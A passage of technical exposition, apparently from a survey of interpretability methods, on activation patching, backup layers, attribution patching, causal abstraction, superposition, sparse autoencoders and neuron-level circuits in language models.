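An indirect effect also depends on how the experimenter changes the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise, as in causal tracing, with replacing words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". On 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of the MLPs around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared with replaced words. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they restored at once.

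They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training, so that it stops working normally. The test with Mary and John provides some evidence for this. Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to, and on unaltered prompts they gave "John" an average of 58% of their attention. When the experimenters replaced the second "Mary" with "John", which makes "Mary" the right answer, the heads attended to "Mary" in the same way. When the experimenters added noise to the second "Mary" instead, the heads divided their attention between "John" (26%) and "Mary" (21%).

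The damage from noise was also harder to repair. The experimenters restored an earlier group of heads whose output steers the copying heads away from one of the names. On a scale where 0 is the altered run and 1 is the normal run, this returned the model to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words where possible, though they do not dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

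They also examined restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done in causal tracing. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum of the separate effects. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak. As with the two neurons that are both necessary, the layers may do something together that none can do alone, so a window's peak shouldn't be credited to its middle layer.

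Whether a component is detected can depend on which output is measured. Head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small makes the model less likely to give the right name. After a swap, the average probability of the original answer is down to 0.03, so patching this head can lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant below −0.027. The head's effect was −0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability. They found it when they measured the difference between the logits of the two names, which has no such limit on how far it can fall.

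Vig and colleagues' ratio of pronoun probabilities does well by this standard, because its logarithm is exactly the difference between the two logits. Causal tracing measures the probability of the right answer, so it could fail to detect components that suppress that answer when the altered prompt has already made it very unlikely.

The result also depends on which word the experimenter changes. Changing the second "Mary" revealed at most one of the three main copying heads, whereas changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every method. An indirect effect is therefore specific to the inputs being compared. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (November 2026) still lists the replacement value, the output measure and the set of reference inputs as choices that researchers often leave unstated.

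### Later layers that compensate

In the function for which either neuron is enough, both neurons are active all the time. A network can also have a backup that becomes active only after the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a version of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts about facts and measured each layer's importance to the model's top answer in two ways:

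- They multiplied the layer's output by the matrix that turns the final activations into logits. This gives what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, with every other layer held at its normal value.
- They replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt, let all later layers respond, and measured the change in the logit. They repeated this with 15 replacement prompts.

They call these the direct and total effects of the layer. Vig and colleagues use the same terms for the effects of changing the input rather than a layer.

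For most prompts and layers, the second measure was smaller than the first, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. Ablating attention layer 18, for instance, made attention layer 20 contribute more and made some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lower it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer adds 10 to the logit and later layers restore 7 after its removal, ablation gives it a score of only 3.

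McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why a zero result is ambiguous. Let u be the input, let x be a component that normally copies it, and let the output be

y = x + f(x, u)

In one version, f is 0 when x = u and becomes u when x changes. Setting x to zero then leaves y unchanged, although x normally supplies the whole output. In the other version, f is always −x, so a later part of the network cancels whatever x contributes and y is always zero. Ablating x again has no effect, so ablation gives x the same score in both versions, even though x never influences the output in the second.

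An earlier study of GPT-2 small suggested that dropout causes such backups. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that still work when this happens. They tested whole layers, so they did not measure how strongly networks compensate for the loss of a single neuron. Gandelsman and colleagues' results for CLIP suggest that compensation matters for neurons as well, at least when an experimenter removes a whole layer of them.

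If removing one component activates another, ablating the second as well should reveal that it is a backup. In the simple example, b seems useless until a is set to zero, and then removing b lowers f from 1 to 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this idea to look for backup heads in GPT-2 small. Across four replacement values, including zero and the mean, rankings from single ablations picked out the true backups with an AUROC of 0.603 to 0.753, compared with 0.941 to 0.974 for conditional rankings. The replacement value mattered much less for the conditional rankings.

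Some of what looks like compensation may also be ordinary behaviour. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. The cosine between the contributions of neighbouring layers, which is negative when they point in opposing directions, averaged about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern.

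To test whether one layer causes the next one's response, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied a layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B by factors from 0 to 2 before passing it on. As the factor rose, the next layer opposed the contribution more strongly, and this opposition grew almost linearly. When they removed the contribution entirely, some layers, mostly early ones, reversed their response and wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution. The researchers warn that such extreme factors put the model in an unnatural state, and that this reversal may be a separate form of repair.

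If a layer normally cancels part of the output of the layer before it, removing the earlier layer also removes the cancellation. The final output then changes by less than the earlier layer's own contribution, even though no backup has taken over. A gradient through the whole network includes the cancellation as long as it is roughly linear. A measure that holds the later layers fixed omits it, so it can overstate how much of a layer's output remains in the final output.

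### Estimating billions of patches from one gradient

Exact interventions are often too expensive, since each neuron needs its own run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-weight version of Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching replaces these runs with the straight-line estimate from above. With n_clean for a neuron's value on the original prompt and n_other for its value on the second prompt, the estimated change in the output is

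(n_other − n_clean) × ∂L/∂n, with the gradient taken on the original prompt

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give this estimate for every neuron at once. If n_other is zero, the formula becomes minus gradient times activation. The minus sign appears because the formula estimates the change after the replacement rather than the amount lost.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared such estimates with real patches in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. They focused on important components that the estimate misses. Components that it wrongly ranks high are a smaller problem, because a researcher can patch the top candidates and discard the false ones.

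The gradient can miss components where a function levels off, as min(1, h) does. An attention head turns its scores into weights that add up to one, and when one weight is already close to one, small changes to the scores hardly move it. The gradient is then almost zero, even though the value from the other prompt might completely change where the head attends. Kramár and colleagues correct this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This greatly reduced the number of missed components and added less computation than two extra runs.

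The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 through one route and lowers it by 9 through another, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the second route by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. To counter this, the researchers repeat the estimate many times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and average the absolute values. Blocking a layer on one of the routes prevents the cancellation.

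In one example, three neurons rose sharply in the ranking after this correction. For two of them, the effect through the direct route was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a typical ratio of 0.77 among neurons with a direct route. Other routes must therefore have cancelled most of the direct effect in these two neurons. The third had no direct route, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect routes.

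The corrected method, AtP*, found the most important components with fewer runs than the alternatives tested, which included patching random sets and dividing the network into blocks. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated. To check for missed components, the researchers patch random subsets of those with low scores and calculate an upper limit on the effect any of them could have.

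AtP* aims to estimate the effect of patching one component at a time in an otherwise normal run. In the function where either neuron is enough, that effect is zero for each neuron, so even a perfect estimate would miss both.

### Mediation as a special case of causal abstraction

A large indirect effect shows that a neuron carries some of the difference between two inputs, but not what the neuron represents or how the network uses it. Causal abstraction is a theory for testing explanations of both. The researcher writes a simple algorithm as a causal model, with a few variables that influence one another, and assigns a group of neurons to each variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable and intervening on the matching neurons always lead to the same answer.

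*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a task on two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and an output that is true when these two agree. The answer is "false" for triangle, triangle, triangle, square, where only the first pair matches, and for square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where only the second pair matches.

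An experimenter can then run the network on the first set of shapes but give the neurons for "first pair matches" the values they have on the second set. According to the algorithm, neither pair matches any more, so the answer should become "true". Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for which every such prediction holds. For a trained network, the share of correct predictions measures how well the algorithm describes it.

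The intervention is ordinary activation patching, but the test is stricter than measuring an indirect effect. The two inputs have the same correct answer, so changing one into the other has zero total effect. The patch should still change the answer to a new one that the algorithm specifies in advance.

Within this theory, mediation analysis uses a model with three variables in a chain:

input → neurons → output

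If the chosen neurons carry the entire effect of changing the input, the causal diagram needs no separate arrow from input to output, and the indirect effect equals the total effect. In the diagram for ablation, the input and a switch, set to either "intact" or "removed", both point to the output, and the input does not affect the switch. This diagram has no variable for the value that the neurons represent. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can help to show whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

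If integrated gradients uses the layer's activations on another input as its baseline, instead of zero, the scores add up to the difference between the normal output and the output with the whole layer patched. Attribution and intervention can therefore measure the same change. Patching the layer directly is a more efficient way to calculate that change, but integrated gradients also divides it among the neurons.

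Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect in the opposite direction from Vig and colleagues. They start with the changed input and put the neuron back to its original value:

indirect effect = Y(x₁) − Y(x₁, Z(x₀))

For the cat and the Labrador in the imaginary classifier, the same four runs now give an indirect effect of 4 − 0 = 4 for the ear neuron, whereas Pearl's definition gave 2. The direct effect, Y(x₁) − Y(x₀, Z(x₁)), is 4 − 2 = 2 instead of 0. The extra 2 in each effect comes from the interaction between ears and snout, which Pearl's definition leaves out of both. Because the interaction is counted twice here, the direct and indirect effects add up to 6, although the total effect is only 4.

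## Whether the single neuron is the right thing to test

All these methods need a set of units to score, switch off or patch, and researchers have often used neurons. But a network may spread one concept over many neurons or pack several concepts into one, so an effect measured on a single neuron can be exact and still be hard to interpret. Neurons that combine several concepts are common. Even in CLIP, where most of a small sample of neurons looked interpretable, 18% responded to several things.

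### Three features in two neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) used very small networks to study a likely cause of polysemantic neurons. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, works as long as few features are present at the same time.

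For example, suppose that a layer has two neurons, p and q, but the network needs to recognize cats, cars and lettering. A cat sets (p, q) to (1, 0), a car sets them to (0, 1), and lettering sets them to (1, 1). The next layer then computes

- cat = max(0, p − q)
- car = max(0, q − p)
- lettering = max(0, p + q − 1)

For each of the three, the right detector gives 1 and the other two give 0. A picture with both a cat and a car also produces (1, 1), so the network wrongly detects lettering. If such pictures are rare, representing a third feature is worth the occasional mistake.

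Both neurons are polysemantic, since p responds to cats and lettering, and q responds to cars and lettering. The table shows what the next layer detects after each of two interventions.

| Picture | p, q | No intervention | Neuron p set to zero | Direction (1, 1) removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | cat | nothing | cat |
| Car | 0, 1 | car | car | car |
| Lettering | 1, 1 | lettering | car | nothing |

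Ablating p damages two features and makes lettering look like a car. The last column uses the projection that Hilton and colleagues applied to the CoinRun agent, and only lettering disappears. The cat's activations change from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), but p − q is still 1, so the network still detects the cat.

Using directions doesn't completely solve the problem. The cat direction is (1, 0), the same as neuron p, so removing it has the same side effects as ablating that neuron. Three directions in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to one another. More generally, when a layer has more features than neurons, some features must overlap.

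### A neuron whose meaning depends on the dataset

Researchers can also be wrong about what a neuron responds to. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten from each collection that most activated a given neuron. The neurons were the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for a special token. Researchers often use these numbers to represent the whole sentence.

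In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active when somebody asked what a song meant. In Wikipedia passages, it was most active on sentences that began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, it was most active on sentences about people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each set of sentences on its own suggested a clear meaning for the neuron.

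To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but only 14% of the random ones. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and nearby sentences tend to be about similar things. The sentences that score highest in any direction may therefore come from one small neighbourhood and resemble one another, even if the direction has no general meaning. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that others did not.

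The result supports checking a neuron's label on several datasets, but not replacing neurons with directions, because random directions produced patterns just as often (82% of sets). For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency still rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets, which is far more than chance would produce. The study did not intervene on any neurons, so it did not test whether a neuron with an unclear meaning has a consistent effect on the output.

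### Learning directions with and without a hypothesis

A layer has infinitely many directions, so a program has to learn useful ones instead of testing them all. One method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. It rotates the layer's activations and adjusts the rotation until patching a few of the new coordinates changes the model's answers as the hypothesis predicts.

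Such a flexible search might find directions that produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that methods like DAS can create interpretability illusions of their own. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

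A sparse autoencoder needs no hypothesis. It is a small network that learns to describe a layer's activations x with a few features from a long list. It first calculates the feature values f and then uses them to rebuild the activations:

f = max(0, W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

W₁, W₂, b and c are learned numbers. The list f is usually several times longer than x, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. In a common version, training minimizes

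‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. With three features, an autoencoder could in principle recover the cat, car and lettering directions from the two neurons above.

The reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, and the penalty itself causes some of the error. Suppose an activation has length 1 and a single feature points in the same direction. Training sets f to 1 − λ/2, the value that minimizes (1 − f)² + λf. With λ = 0.2, f is 0.9, so the reconstruction is 10% too short. Newer designs can avoid this shrinkage, for instance by keeping a fixed number of the largest features instead of using a penalty, but their reconstructions still have some error.

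This error, x − x̂, complicates causal experiments. If experimenters discard it, they change the model's behaviour before altering any feature, and if they add it back, part of the model's calculation stays unexplained. Even a small error doesn't prove that the model uses these particular features, because nobody knows the true ones in advance.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random autoencoder features with 100 random MLP neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. In a separate manual inspection of 50 of each, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. But a random neuron may have little influence on any given answer, so this comparison doesn't show which unit is better for explaining a particular behaviour.

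### Choosing a unit to suit the question

In their 2024 survey, Mueller and colleagues compare possible mediators by how fine-grained they are, how many there are, and whether they are already part of the model. Neurons have the advantage of already being part of the model, so they need no extra training. Because their number is finite, a researcher can test every one, or estimate its effect with attribution patching, without guessing in advance how the model works.

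Learned directions can represent concepts that no single neuron represents, but finding them takes data and computation. Which directions are found also depends partly on chance in training, and researchers may have to retrain them after the model changes. The survey therefore recommends choosing the unit to suit the goal.

| Goal | Suggested unit | Search method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
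| Locate a behaviour | Neurons, groups of neurons or whole layers | Test every candidate or estimate its effect | The units may be hard to interpret |
| Test a hypothesis about how the model works | Groups of learned directions | DAS or a similar method | Somebody must think of the hypothesis first |
| Explain a behaviour without a hypothesis | Autoencoder features | Train the autoencoder, then intervene on features | Features may be unfaithful to the model and need labels |

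These recommendations rested on few direct comparisons. The survey cites one by Marks and colleagues, in which ablating autoencoder features worked significantly better than ablating neurons. It also calls for standard benchmarks.

### A benchmark for neurons and features

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has two parts. The first tests methods for finding circuits, which are sets of components and connections that are enough to perform a task. Methods based on attribution and on learned masks did best in this part. The second compares units by how well each can isolate one variable in a model's reasoning.

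One of these variables is the carried one in addition. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add to 12, so a person carries a one and gets 42. In 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If part of the model represents the carried one, replacing that part's value during 17 + 25 with its value from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

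A program chose the neurons or autoencoder features for each variable by learning a mask that maximized this score on training examples. DAS learned its own directions, and another baseline replaced the whole list of activations. The table shows the results for Meta's language model Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over its layers.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
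| Answer to a school science question | 88% | 85% | 74% | 68% |
| Position of the right answer among four choices | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Carried one | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |
| Continent of a city | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| Country of a city | 58% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| Language of a city | 63% | 58% | 55% | 47% |

Across this model and Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model from Google, neurons had a higher average score than autoencoder features in all 16 comparisons. The features scored higher only when the best layer was used instead of the average, and then only in Gemma, on three variables, by one percentage point each. DAS beat neurons in 15 of the 16 comparisons. This is unsurprising because only DAS builds its directions for the variable being tested, but it shows that better directions than the neurons exist.

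The result supports single neurons less than it may seem to. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any number in a list of activations. In these tests, the lists were mostly the running totals that pass between layers, not the activations inside an MLP, and the mask could select as many of the numbers as it needed. The benchmark shows that groups of ordinary coordinates can isolate a known variable at least as well as the autoencoder features available at the time. It does not test whether one neuron can do so, or whether a person could have recognized the variable by looking at the neurons.

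### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the wrong numbers. An MLP computes its activations, the aᵢ in the formula for knowledge neurons, and then mixes them into an output. Many earlier studies treated the numbers in this output as the neurons. But the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, which encourages features to align with individual activations, not with individual numbers in the output.

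The test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then tested the highest-scoring neurons on 40 new pairs. With m for the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, they measured

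faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

All removals here are mean ablations, which set the removed neurons to their average values and leave the others working as usual. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it is enough to produce the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can produce the behaviour. In an invented example, suppose m is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron ablated, 3.8 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

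Circuits made from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made from MLP outputs. With integrated gradients for attribution, circuits made from autoencoder features were still slightly smaller than those made from neurons. Using RelP for attribution instead closed the gap. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two different words as two neurons. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons.

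RelP is a form of gradient times activation that treats the most nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention weights, as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. If h = u × v, gradient times activation gives u and v a score of u × v each, which adds up to 2h, so halving the scores brings the total back to h. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needed ten here. Both methods only choose the neurons. The ablations took place in the original model, so RelP's approximations cannot directly inflate the faithfulness figure.

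A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The highest-scoring neuron in one of the agreement circuits takes positive values on the English word "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Both patterns relate to grammar, but few people would guess the neuron's role from them.

Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or reversing a group changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the strength of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state in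 most of 50 such questions.

That is good evidence that some individual neurons have large and understandable effects. It is weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit, which the researchers left out of the six groups. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Six neurons that vote together

The circuits for verbs and capitals began with tasks that people had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched without a task in mind. They scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by gradient times activation on ten million passages of text and looked for groups that scored highly together more often than chance would predict. They then tested the groups on new text in two ways, by removing the group and by removing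 all other MLP neurons in the same layers. The first should change the prediction and the second should not. (A few neurons that are important for a large share of all text stayed on in the second test.)

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model continue with a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the change in the model's predictions, and is 0 if the probabilities of all possible next words stay the same. On 8,000 passages ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed little. Keeping only these six and four always-important neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

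Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect, so testing them one at a time would have missed them all. Neurons are useful units here, but only when tested as a group.

The search found thousands of groups of neurons, for tasks such as closing brackets, copying a name from earlier in the text, and multiplication. But groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in only 10.3% of new passages. When Shilov and colleagues required at least twelve layers, the share fell to 3.3%. The remaining passages may depend on calculations that involve many more neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups.

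### Features that turn out to be neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are related to autoencoders. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using only a few active features, so it can replace the MLP in a simplified copy of the model. To make the comparison fair, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically about 50. They found that neurons did better on some tests and transcoder features did better on others.

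| Test | Better unit |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions when the units replace an MLP | Neurons, with a learned correction |
| Reconstructing the MLP's output accurately | Transcoder features |
| Recognizing concepts in text from a few units (113 tasks) | Neurons, equal or better in all eight models |
| Having a unit for one particular two-word phrase | Transcoder features |
| Being interpretable at the highest activations | About equal |
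| Being interpretable over the whole range of activations | Transcoder features |

The first result weakens one of the main arguments for neurons, because the selected neurons preserved the model's predictions poorly without the correction, an extra matrix that has to be trained. Transcoders did much better than neurons on two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. Superposition would be expected to spread such rare and specific concepts over many neurons.

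Transcoder features and neurons also overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features have nearly the same input and output weights as a single neuron. In the later layers of most of the 13 transcoders they examined, such features accounted for about half or more of all feature activity, though they were much rarer in early layers. A researcher who uses a transcoder to study a late layer may therefore often be studying individual neurons.

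They also argue that these are the only features with a stable counterpart in the original MLP, since the others tend to change when the transcoder is trained again. Their figures support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared in a second training run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared but only 10,500 matched a neuron, which leaves about 11,500 repeatable features that do not correspond to any single neuron.
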